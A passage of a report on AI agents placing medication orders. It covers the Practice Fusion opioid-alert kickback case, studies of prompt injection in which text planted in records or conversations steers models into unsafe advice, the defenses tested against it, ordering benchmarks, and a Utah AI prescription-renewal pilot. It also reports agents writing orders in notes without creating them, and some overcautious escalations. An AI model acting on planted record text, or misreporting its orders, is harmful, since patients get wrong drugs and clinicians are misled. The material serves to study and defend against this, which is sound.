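| The EHR saved it but doesn't show it yet | Finds no order, so the agent may create a duplicate | May come late |
| The order went to a queue nobody watches | Finds a normal signed order | Never comes |
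| The order is in the wrong patient's record | Finds a normal signed order | Comes as usual, for the wrong patient |

A missing confirmation is useful only if someone notices it, so each type of order needs a deadline for confirmation. For an injection due this evening, the software might alert the resident if the pharmacy has not confirmed within half an hour. For a psychiatric visit in four weeks, it could check for a booking after two or three days. That check would have found the lost order in Spokane weeks before the man called the crisis line.

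Confirmation that the pharmacy has an order doesn't prove that the patient got the drug. The record of the injection is better evidence, though some nurses in Koppel's study recorded doses before the patient took them. The deadline check should also run outside the agent, in ordinary software, because an agent that has marked its task complete may not check again. Someone on the ward has to be responsible for the list of overdue orders, or it will become another queue that nobody knows about.

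## Outside influence on what is ordered

The baclofen default and the lost orders in Spokane were accidents. People other than the doctor and patient can also influence orders on purpose. In the best-documented case, a drug company paid an EHR vendor to promote opioids.

### The pain alert at Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion gave its EHR free to tens of thousands of clinicians and earned part of its income from drug companies that paid it to create alerts. From 2013 it sought such a deal with Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin and other extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose and death than immediate-release ones. Practice Fusion later admitted to the arrangement in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which refers to Purdue only as "Pharma Co. X". Purdue admitted its own part in November 2020, according to the Justice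 Department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

Practice Fusion and Purdue first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but instead developed an alert to increase sales. In March 2015, Practice Fusion proposed targeting patients who had never taken opioids and patients taking immediate-release opioids. Its staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. One employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

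Purdue's marketing department paid for the project under a $959,700 contract. The contract included a promise that the alert would follow national guidelines. But Purdue's marketers reviewed the drafts and asked for extended-release opioids to appear as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing these drugs for pain, approved the change.

The finished product had three steps:

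1. An alert encouraged the clinician to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had at least two scores of 4 or more within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain, another alert suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. A last alert called for a follow-up plan, which the clinician chose from a menu of nine options.

One option in the alert was "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)", listed alongside physical therapy and acetaminophen with nothing to show that doctors should try those first. In March 2016, while the companies were designing the alert, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline that recommended non-opioid treatment over opioids for chronic pain, and starting with an immediate-release opioid if a patient did need one. People at both companies read the guideline but did not build its recommendations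 into the alert.

The alert went live on 6 July 2016 and ran until spring 2019. It appeared about 230 million times.

### Why doctors could not see the influence

Doctors saw the alert as objective medical guidance, according to the Justice Department's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*. It did not look like an advertisement, because the menu named no brand and asking patients about pain is a normal part of care. A doctor reading the nine options could not tell that a marketing department had requested one of them. Purdue could still profit from a prompt for the whole class of drugs because, by its own account to Practice Fusion, it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids.

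The number of prescriptions the alert caused is uncertain. Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. But the alert's later steps appeared for patients in pain, whose doctors would probably prescribe more opioids anyway. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) includes the government's claim that the alert caused "tens of thousands of additional prescriptions", which the company had to admit only if it broke the agreement.

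In December 2016, Practice Fusion showed Purdue that prescribing had shifted towards extended-release opioids. The same presentation reported that pain had fallen in only 39% of patients taking them, the lowest share of any treatment compared. Those patients may have had worse pain to begin with, but the figures gave neither company a medical reason to continue. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the program, but it ran for more than two years after that.

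Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million: a $25.4 million criminal fine, the $959,700 it had earned from the contract, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The civil settlement also covered alleged kickbacks for 13 other alerts, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. The company did not admit to those kickbacks, and no court ruled on them.

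### The same method used openly

Hospitals also steer prescribing deliberately, often for good reasons. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) tested a smaller default quantity for new opioid prescriptions at 32 primary care practices and 4 emergency departments in the Bronx. The researchers randomly assigned half the sites to a default of 10 tablets, which doctors could change. The other sites kept their usual settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank field. The analysis covered 21,331 patients.

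| Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | Default of 10 | Usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 38.3% | 28.4% |
| After the change | 54.1% | 36.0% |

After adjustment, the new default raised the share of small prescriptions by 7.6 percentage points (confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2). Doctors were already prescribing fewer tablets everywhere, so a simple before-and-after comparison at the sites with the new default would have doubled the apparent effect.

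Bachhuber and colleagues also estimated that the default cut the average prescription by 2.1 tablets. That estimate is less certain because it depends on the statistical adjustment. The unadjusted average fell by about 7 tablets with the new default and by about 10 without it. Patients overall did not seek significantly more care in the following month. But in an exploratory analysis, the new default led to more repeat prescriptions and emergency visits among patients on the most tightly controlled opioids than among those on other opioids, so 10 tablets may have been too few for some patients in the first group.

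Other defaults have had larger effects. Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, found that the share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7% when a Pennsylvania health system made a 90-day supply the default. Penn Medicine's *Default options increase generic prescribing rates* describes a pilot in which generic prescribing rose from about 75% to over 98% when doctors saw only generic drugs unless they asked for the full list. These effects may be larger because doctors seldom have a strong reason to prefer a brand name or a shorter supply of statins, whereas the right number of opioid tablets varies more between patients.

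A default can also increase prescribing. In a randomized study in emergency departments by Montoy and colleagues, summarized in The Hospitalist, doctors prescribed 0.19 more opioid tablets for each tablet added to the default. If that rate holds over a wider range, raising a default from 10 to 30 tablets would add about four tablets to the average prescription.

A doctor may be unable to tell from the screen whether a default was chosen to benefit patients or a sponsor. To tell the difference, a hospital needs a record of who requested each setting, who paid for it and what evidence supported it. The Bronx researchers published their reasons, their method and the possible harms.

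Agents could make a sponsor's influence harder to find, though this is an inference. Investigators could read Practice Fusion's menu and compare it with the CDC guideline. With an agent, the influence might come from its hidden instructions or the sources it searches, and it might affect only some patients. Each order could look reasonable, and the bias might be visible only across thousands of them. With the pain alert, a doctor still had to choose the opioid, but an agent that releases direct orders could turn a sponsor's preference into a prescription by itself.

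### When a model takes record text as an instruction

Purdue needed a contract with the vendor to influence orders, but someone who can add text to a patient's record might be able to influence a language model's orders without one.

A model receives its instructions and the patient's record together as text. If a note, a patient's message or an uploaded document contains words written to steer the model, the model may act on them. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls this prompt injection and defines it as input that the model interprets as instructions rather than data. A fixed rule that compares a dose with a kidney test result doesn't have this weakness, because it never interprets the notes.

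In the peer-reviewed study *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested whether planted text could make models give unsafe recommendations. They ran 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, covering 12 medical situations, and planted text in half of them. The models gave an unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with planted text (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 without it. Some of the recommendations were for pregnant patients to take drugs that cause severe birth defects. In a smaller test on the leading models of October 2025, the attack worked in 14 of 15 attempts.

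The study shows that the weakness exists, but the 94.4% figure is not an estimate of how often an ordering agent would fail. The researchers planted the text in conversations, not in medical records, and no agent placed an order. No clinician reviewed the advice, and newer models may be more resistant.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested conditions closer to those in a hospital by planting text in the case description that a model reads before making a decision. They tested single models and systems in which several AI agents discuss a case. The planted text changed up to 61% of previously correct answers to the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Discussion did not consistently prevent this, because every agent read the same text. One system that had recommended preventive medicine for a newborn exposed to HIV recommended reassurance instead after the text was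 planted.

Text planted in the record complicates the use of a second model as a reviewer. Ghafouri's judges caught far more errors when they could see the record's responses, but that access also exposes a judge to any planted text.

### Disclosure and outside oversight

One remedy for hidden sponsorship is to make vendors disclose it. From January 2025, certified EHR software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 kinds of information about the tool, including who funded it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). A federal rule finalized in October 2026 removes that requirement. The government significantly scaled back its original plan for deregulation but kept the removal of the AI disclosures, according to Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026). The changes take effect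 between 27 December 2026 and 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts.

Disclosure would have helped Practice Fusion's customers only up to a point. A line naming Purdue as the funder would have made some doctors suspicious but would not have revealed that marketers had edited the treatment options. Disclosure also depends on an honest vendor, and the government alleged that Practice Fusion had obtained certification for its software by concealing that the software lacked a required function.

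Kickbacks were already illegal, and Practice Fusion admitted it knew it could not lawfully sell alerts on the basis of expected drug sales. The settlement therefore required an independent organization to approve any sponsored alert before release. That organization resigned, and prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had given it too little access and failed to replace it. The company denied breaking the agreement but paid $200,000 and accepted an 11-week extension, according to the Justice Department's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

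### Separating the record from the instructions

An obvious defense against planted text is to mark the record as data and tell the model not to follow instructions inside it. Sakib and colleagues compared this with other defenses on medical exam questions. The table gives results for MDAgents running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3. MDAgents assigns each case to one AI clinician or a team.

| Defense | Successful attacks | Accuracy without an attack |
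|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Markers around the record | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| Warning in the instructions | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Model trained to follow only trusted instructions | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Filter that removes suspicious text | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Check of clinical judgments against the patient's findings | 7.4% | 81.2% |

Markers and warnings made almost no difference here, although a warning helped somewhat with another model, Qwen. Planted text need not look like an instruction. It can read like the opinions doctors write in notes every day, and a filter that removed all of those would remove much of what makes a record useful.

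The researchers designed the last defense in the table. It separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations, without trying to identify planted text. A model then checks each judgment against the findings alone, and the system decides again without the judgments that fail. This cut successful attacks to between 4% and 7% across all the systems tested on these questions. It worked less well on another test with written recommendations, where 12% to 20% of the answers were still harmful.

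This defense treats findings such as weights and test results as evidence, so it would probably do little against false ones. Even a 4% success rate is worse than it sounds, because an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again in other records.

### Limits outside the model

A hospital can also restrict what an agent can order, whatever text it has read. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) notes that requiring a model's output to follow a fixed format can reduce the risk from injected text, but that such text can still influence the decision. An order for the wrong drug can still fit the format, so the limits have to cover the drug and dose as well.

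The record system could limit what the agent orders, for example by enforcing maximum doses and refusing any order for an extended-release opioid from the agent's account. Ordinary software would apply these limits without reading the notes, so text planted there could not override them. The agent also must not have permission to change the limits or use another account. None of these studies tested such limits on an ordering agent, so the value of the limits is inferred from how they work.

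Fixed limits would not catch a normal dose that doesn't suit the patient, like some the NHS model recommended, or a missing treatment, as in the newborn's case. Somebody also has to choose the limits, and if a vendor supplies the list of permitted drugs, a sponsor could try to influence it as Purdue influenced the menu. The hospital's own pharmacists should therefore approve the list and every change to it.

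The hospital should also keep a copy of everything the agent read before each order. If a pharmacist finds an order that makes no sense for the patient, staff can then trace it to a particular document and search other patients' records for the same text.

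## Testing an agent before it can write orders

Before an agent writes orders for real patients, a hospital can test it on fictitious ones, as hospitals already do with their ordering systems. These tests can show whether the agent copies a wrong unit or sends orders to a queue nobody watches.

### The Leapfrog test

The Leapfrog Group, an American organization that publishes hospital safety results, includes a simulation in its annual survey. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. A hospital downloads fictitious patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them in its own EHR as if it had admitted them. A clinician who knows the system then orders drugs for these patients and records how the software responds. Nearly all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which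 a drug injured or killed someone. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that set off a correct warning or a block.

The test also contains harmless control orders. Without them, a hospital could score 100% by turning on an alert for everything. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on the controls or take longer than six hours. Fewer than 1% of hospitals are disqualified each year.

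Classen and colleagues analyzed 8,657 yearly results from 2,314 hospitals.

| Type of check | Average score, 2009 | Average score, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergies | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| All basic checks, such as allergies, interactions and single doses | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| All advanced checks, such as laboratory results, age and daily dose | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drugs unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |
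| Whole test | 53.9% | 65.6% |

The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812 over the period, so the two averages come from largely different hospitals. Participation was voluntary, and hospitals that volunteer probably care more about safety than the rest, which suggests the true national average was lower.

Most of the NHS model's mistakes involved context, such as restarting drugs that a frail patient had stopped. Hospital software is worst at advanced checks, which depend on context, so a hospital's existing alerts may be poor at catching similar errors by an agent.

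According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital meets the current standard if prescribers enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer and the system warns of at least 60% of common, serious errors. A hospital can therefore pass even if its software misses 40% of these errors.

Higher scores seem to go with safer care. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which hospitals had 4 fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in score. That relationship can't hold over a wide range, since a hospital with 10 such injuries per 100 admissions would reach zero after two or three such increases. But it suggests that the test measures something relevant to safety.

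Leapfrog tests the system installed at each hospital because testing a vendor's own copy would show little about how the installed one performs. Hospitals often buy the EHR and the drug-safety software from different companies, and they can configure both in many ways. The choice of vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation in scores. At least one hospital using each of the nine leading systems had a perfect score, but no vendor's customers averaged above 67.4%. A vendor's own tests of an agent would have the same limit, because agents also depend on local settings.

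The Leapfrog test supplies the dangerous orders itself, so it measures only how well the system's checks catch them. An agent needs the same test, run through the interface it uses to enter orders in the health record, and a second test to measure how often it writes dangerous orders.

### Agents in simulated records

The best-known test of the second kind is MedAgentBench, the simulated record that Ghafouri and Zhan and colleagues adapted for their experiments. *MedAgentBench* (2025) has ten types of task, set in the records of 100 patients. A task might require the agent to look up a laboratory value, check how old it is and order a new test if necessary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the first 12 models tested, completed 69.67% of the tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025).

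A second version changed the software around the model. *Medmarks* (2026) lists a revised prompt, tools for calculation and formatting, and a memory that adds an instruction after each failure. The second version also added 300 multi-step tasks to test whether agents could handle unfamiliar work. With these changes, GPT-4.1 reached 91%, according to *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4.1 was not among the first 12 models, so the improvement can't all be credited to the new software.

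By July 2026 several models scored around 90% or higher. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Cura 1T*, report 94.0% for their own medical model, 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. The test has 300 tasks, so first and second place differ by one task. Chen and colleagues kept the test tasks out of their training data, but they used the scores to decide which versions of their model to keep, which may have favored versions that happened to suit this test. Before the extra training, their model often chose the right action but wrote an order that the record server rejected because a field was missing or a code was wrong.

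The tasks are short, which helps explain the high scores. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Its tasks need 27 tool calls on average, and the record actually saves what the agent writes. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks.

The scoring is strict. Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint in it. In an example on the project's website, Liu and colleagues present a patient whose adrenal glands make too little hormone and who feels increasingly tired. The agent has to:

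- find the relevant results and the current hydrocortisone dose
- recognize that 15 mg a day is at the low end of the normal range
- propose a specific new dose
- create a referral to a cardiologist
- plan for what to do if the symptoms continue
- write up the whole plan without an unsafe recommendation

Ordinary software checks that the referral exists, while a language model grades most of the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints in the run shown on the site.

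The best model in the original study, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks in an average run. Of its failed checkpoints, 42.5% involved clinical reasoning, 28.1% documentation, 19.4% carrying out an action and 10.0% finding data. It left out details, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning, more often than it reached a wrong conclusion, which was rare. When it failed to carry out an action, it had usually described the right order in its note but never created it, so a doctor who read only the note would think the order existed.

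Newer models still have trouble at that step. *InclusionMed* (2026) ran PhysicianBench on 22 models in the fall of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. The top ten models overall together failed 912 of 6,700 checkpoints, about 14%. About half of those failures involved reasoning, largely because reasoning checkpoints are the most common, but the typical failure rate was highest for carrying out actions, at 17.4%.

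A 14% failure rate per checkpoint still leaves many tasks incomplete. If failures were independent, a model with that rate would complete a seven-checkpoint task only about 35% of the time (0.86⁷ ≈ 0.35). Real failures tend to cluster in harder tasks, so the true figure is probably higher. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged about 56% across PhysicianBench and a set of 22 medical computing tasks, a figure inferred from the averages in *InclusionMed*.

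Scores also depend on the software around the model. In *MedHarnessBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 38% of the PhysicianBench tasks with its standard tools and 45% with tools and instructions designed for medicine. The model's published score may therefore not apply to the product a hospital buys.

An agent can diagnose a case correctly and still fail to write the right orders. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but carried out all the required clinical actions in only 44.1%. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 87.4% and 39.3%.

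### An agent compared with physicians

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) is the most ambitious comparison with doctors. It tested an agent called MIRA on 574 emergency cases from a Boston hospital. Working in a test record that used the FHIR data standard, MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, read the results, made a diagnosis and ordered treatment.

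MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of the cases, with rates from 72.4% for pneumonia to 98.6% for appendicitis. Physicians worked through 311 of the same cases using the same simulated patient and record. MIRA was right in 87.8% of these cases, four board-certified physicians in 78.1%, and a group of four residents and two specialists in 71.1%.

A hospital considering write access can learn more from the prescriptions than from the diagnoses. A physician checked 468 prescriptions, written for 56 patients, and found 11 wrong doses, 8 wrong units and 15 wrong routes. Each type of error occurred in only 2% to 3% of prescriptions, but a ward gives many drugs a day, so the errors would add up. MIRA's tools allowed only valid choices for fields such as the route, but a valid choice could still be the wrong one.

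The referees raised serious objections, which *Nature* published with the authors' replies in the *Peer Review File*.

| Objection | Response |
|---|---|
| Four of the six physicians in the first comparison were residents. | The authors recruited the four board-certified physicians, who did better than the first group but worse than MIRA. |
| Models from the same family as MIRA graded the results. | A physician checked the grading and found high agreement, with no sign of bias towards either side. |
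| The simulated patient spoke from a discharge summary, so it told a clearer story than a real patient would. | The authors checked 933 conversations and found none in which the patient gave away the diagnosis. They still list the tidy answers as a limitation. |
| MIRA ordered more of the available blood tests than the physicians did (51.1% against 28.3% for the board-certified group). | The extra tests were cheap blood tests, and MIRA did not order more scans. |
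| The hospital had admitted every patient in the data. | In 80 added cases, MIRA admitted everyone who needed it, and also 9 of the 42 patients who could have gone home. |
| The model might have seen the public data during training. | The authors acknowledged that the results may be an upper bound. |

One objection to the paper shows how a scoring rule can distort a comparison between an agent and doctors. In the first version, MIRA matched 94.6% of the drugs that patients had been taking at home, and physicians matched 5.1%. Nearly all of that gap came from the scoring rule. MIRA was instructed to list every drug, while physicians often wrote the equivalent of "continue home meds", which is normal practice but was scored as no match. After the authors gave credit for such entries, the board-certified physicians differed from the hospital's record in only 11.5% of decisions.

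The remaining 11.5% is ambiguous too. A referee pointed out that several treatments may be acceptable for the same patient, or that the simulation may have given the physicians too little information. So an order that differs from the hospital's record is not necessarily an error, and an agent that matches the record may just be reproducing one hospital's habits.

The study is good evidence that an agent can manage a whole emergency visit in a simulation. It is weaker evidence that MIRA is better than doctors, because the doctors had to use an unfamiliar chat interface with no patient in front of them. Ferber and colleagues call for prospective studies in real hospitals, and they expect the first uses to be narrow tasks that a physician reviews.

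### The same patient, five times

Most of these tests score one attempt at each task or average the scores of several. A hospital also needs to know whether an agent would write the same order if given the same case again.

In September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran MedAgentBench tasks repeatedly with every input unchanged. They chose 50 tasks, ten from each of the five types that can involve writing to the record. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card. They ran each task five times per model at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects each word the model produces, for a total of 1,000 runs.

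The researchers then compared the orders themselves, checking their full content and the address the model sent them to. Two orders counted as different even if only the label beside the procedure code differed. The table shows the number of tasks out of 50.

| | Qwen, temperature 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
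| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs had an order and others had none | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| A clinical code, value, drug or dose differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Orders differed but the benchmark's verdict did not | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |

At the higher temperature, Llama produced different sets of orders across the five runs in all 43 tasks where it produced an order. The dose differed in three tasks and the drug in five. Much more often, the model requested a different test or procedure, or recorded a different value.

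For 22 of those 43 tasks, the benchmark marked all five runs as failures, so a published score would have shown no instability. An agent that omits a referral in one run and orders the wrong test in the next fails both times, although the two errors could affect a patient very differently. The study therefore shows that these models can fail the same task in different ways. No task passed all five runs while the clinical content of its orders changed, so the study does not show that an agent's orders can also vary in this way when it passes every run.

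The study also exposed a weakness in the benchmark. MedAgentBench never saves an agent's orders, because restarting the record for every task would take about 90 seconds. It checks only that the order is in a readable format, then returns a success message. The models sometimes sent an order to the record server's general address instead of the address for that type of order. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order to both addresses on the real server, the server created the order at the correct address and rejected it at the general one. In the benchmark, an agent would have received a success message either way and had no reason to try again.

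The benchmark doesn't execute orders, as its developers disclosed. This shortcut didn't inflate the study's scores, because none of the 251 successful runs had used an address that the server would refuse. But it means the benchmark can't test whether an agent can recover from a rejection.

The percentages come from two models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they don't describe frontier agents. Both models passed only 18% to 31% of their runs, and many of the failures came from having to write their own network requests, which the benchmark's first version required. The results are still relevant to hospitals that might choose a small model to keep patient data on their own machines.

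Larger models are inconsistent too, at least in whether they complete a task. In the PhysicianBench study, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks in an average run but only 28% in all three runs. About 40% of its successes in an average run were on tasks it failed in at least one other run. Liu and colleagues did not compare the orders between runs, so it is unknown how much they varied.

Setting a model's temperature to zero may not make its answers consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues got identical text on every repeat when the model handled one request at a time. When the same computer was handling other requests, 4 of 12 repeated prompts produced more than one answer. The prompts were short clinical questions, not orders, but a hospital's agent would normally run on a computer that also serves other users.

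### How much a clean result can prove

If an agent handles 250 test cases and reviewers find no serious errors, its true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero, because a rare error may not have come up.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result 5% of the time:

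**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 cases it gives 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. An agent that makes a serious error in 1.2% of cases would still complete the test without making one about one time in 20.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest compatible error rate | Serious errors at that rate, with 1,000 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 5.4% | 54 a day |
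| 250 | 1.2% | 12 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |

The first row gives the size of MIRA's first safety check, in which a physician found no severe drug interactions and no doses unsuited to the patient's kidney function. That result is encouraging, but the check was too small to rule out a problem that affects one patient in 20. A referee called the check limited, and the safety evaluation was later extended to all the cases.

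A hospital would need about 30,000 cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. If reviewers found one error, it would need about 47,000 cases in total.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and a test of an agent can easily break them.

The test cases have to be independent. The 300 tasks in MedAgentBench are 30 variations on each of ten types, so an agent that handles one variation correctly will probably handle most of the others of that type. Success on all 300 is therefore weaker evidence than success on 300 unrelated patients would be. Five runs of the same case also don't count as five independent cases.

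The test cases also have to resemble the agent's real work. If most of them are routine refills, a clean result is weak evidence that the agent can handle a patient with failing kidneys who takes 15 drugs.

The agent must stay the same for earlier test cases to count fully as evidence, because a new model, a changed prompt or an update to the EHR can alter the error rate. If the developers fix each failure and rerun the same cases until all pass, the final clean run proves very little about the error rate.

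Finally, reviewers must recognize every serious error. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. If reviewers of orders missed the same share and found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3.6%, three times the usual limit.

### A sequence of tests

A simulation of a few hundred cases can reveal common errors with little effort, but it cannot establish that serious errors are very rare. It therefore makes sense to start with quick, safe tests and to use real patients' data only for an agent that has passed them. The sequence below combines methods from these studies. Nobody has yet shown that an agent that passes every test in it is safe.

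The hospital can start by sending a Leapfrog-style set of dangerous orders through the same route the agent will use, to check whether the alerts fire. Staff would then give the agent requests that could lead it into similar errors, such as changing a dose to 160 mg when the existing order is in mg per kg, or preventing clots in a man whose reaction to heparin appears only in a scanned letter. The test requests should also include harmless ones, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. The hospital should keep the cases private so that no vendor can train an agent on them.

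Next, staff would run every case several times and compare the orders field by field. Five runs will reveal frequent differences but can miss rare ones. An error that occurs in one run out of 20 has about a 23% chance of appearing in five runs (1 − 0.95⁵), so staff would run the most dangerous cases many more times.

The share of cases in which at least two runs differ can only rise as the hospital adds runs, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also report how often two runs of the same case differ. If four of five runs produce the same order and one produces none, 4 of the 10 possible pairs differ, or 40%. This percentage can be compared between a test with five runs and one with 20. A pharmacist should judge which differences matter, since two orders can be worded differently but have the same effect.

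The hospital should then let the agent save its orders in a test copy of the EHR. This copy needs the same order sets, locations and alerts as the live system, or the test could miss a local fault like the unknown queue in Spokane. Staff would deliberately reject some orders and delay or drop some replies, then compare the record with what the agent reported and check that each order reached the right work list exactly once. PhysicianBench sets up a fresh copy of the record for every task so that one test doesn't affect the next.

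If the agent passes, it can run silently while clinicians work. It would read real patients' records and prepare orders, but it would have no permission to release them and no clinician would see them. Penda Health did something similar when its model reviewed the visits of clinicians who never saw its alerts. A silent run can supply thousands of the ordinary, untidy cases that a simulation lacks.

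The agent must see only what the clinician could see before ordering. If the clinician's order is already in the record, the agent can copy it and appear to agree. When the two orders differ, reviewers should judge them without knowing which came from the agent, because the clinician's may be the wrong one. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the orders that match, since the agent and the clinician could have missed the same thing.

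A silent run can't show what would have happened if the agent had been in charge, because once the clinician gives a drug that the agent would not have given, every later test result reflects the clinician's choice. A silent run also can't show how carefully doctors will check the agent's drafts once they see them, or what they will stop noticing once the agent is usually right. A hospital can measure that only after the agent's orders begin to reach people, while it can still limit which orders do.

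## Granting authority in stages and monitoring its use

Utah has a public plan for giving an AI system authority over prescriptions in stages. The system, made by the online health assistant company Doctronic, began renewing prescriptions for Utah residents in January 2026. Renewals are easier than most hospital orders because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient already takes it. Success in Utah would therefore be only weak evidence for letting an agent start drugs on a hospital ward, where the plan's weaknesses would probably matter more.

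### How the Utah pilot works

Utah law lets the state's AI office temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI products. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, lets Doctronic's AI renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, including statins, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners, but excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

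A request goes through five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient sends a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs, for a more recent prescription.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.
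5. The AI either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The AI must escalate a renewal if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, or if the case is complex or falls outside guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI and can also send it to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce describes more concrete triggers for another renewal pilot, run by the company Legion: suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania, and pregnancy. It is much easier to test whether an AI escalates every pregnant patient than whether it escalates every "complex" case.

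Doctors review less as the pilot advances.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

On the scale from A0 to A4, phase one is A2 and phase two is the start of A3. Press accounts describe the phases differently from the signed text. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug and then 10%, and other coverage puts the 10% sample in phase two. The signed text is more reliable, although the state can amend it in writing. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. By the rule of three, the rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2% even if none occurred in the 250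 patients.

Reviewers would be slow to detect a repeated error in phase three. If doctors reviewed 10% of renewals, the AI could make the same mistake in 29 patients before there was a 95% chance that a reviewer had seen one of them (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). With a 5% sample, it would take 59 patients. If reviewers recognized only a third of the errors they saw, like the doctors who checked AI-drafted messages, it would take 89 patients with a 10% sample to reach a 95% chance that a reviewer had recognized the mistake.

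### What the first results measure

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97%. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. The table converts these percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

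| Outcome | Cases per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
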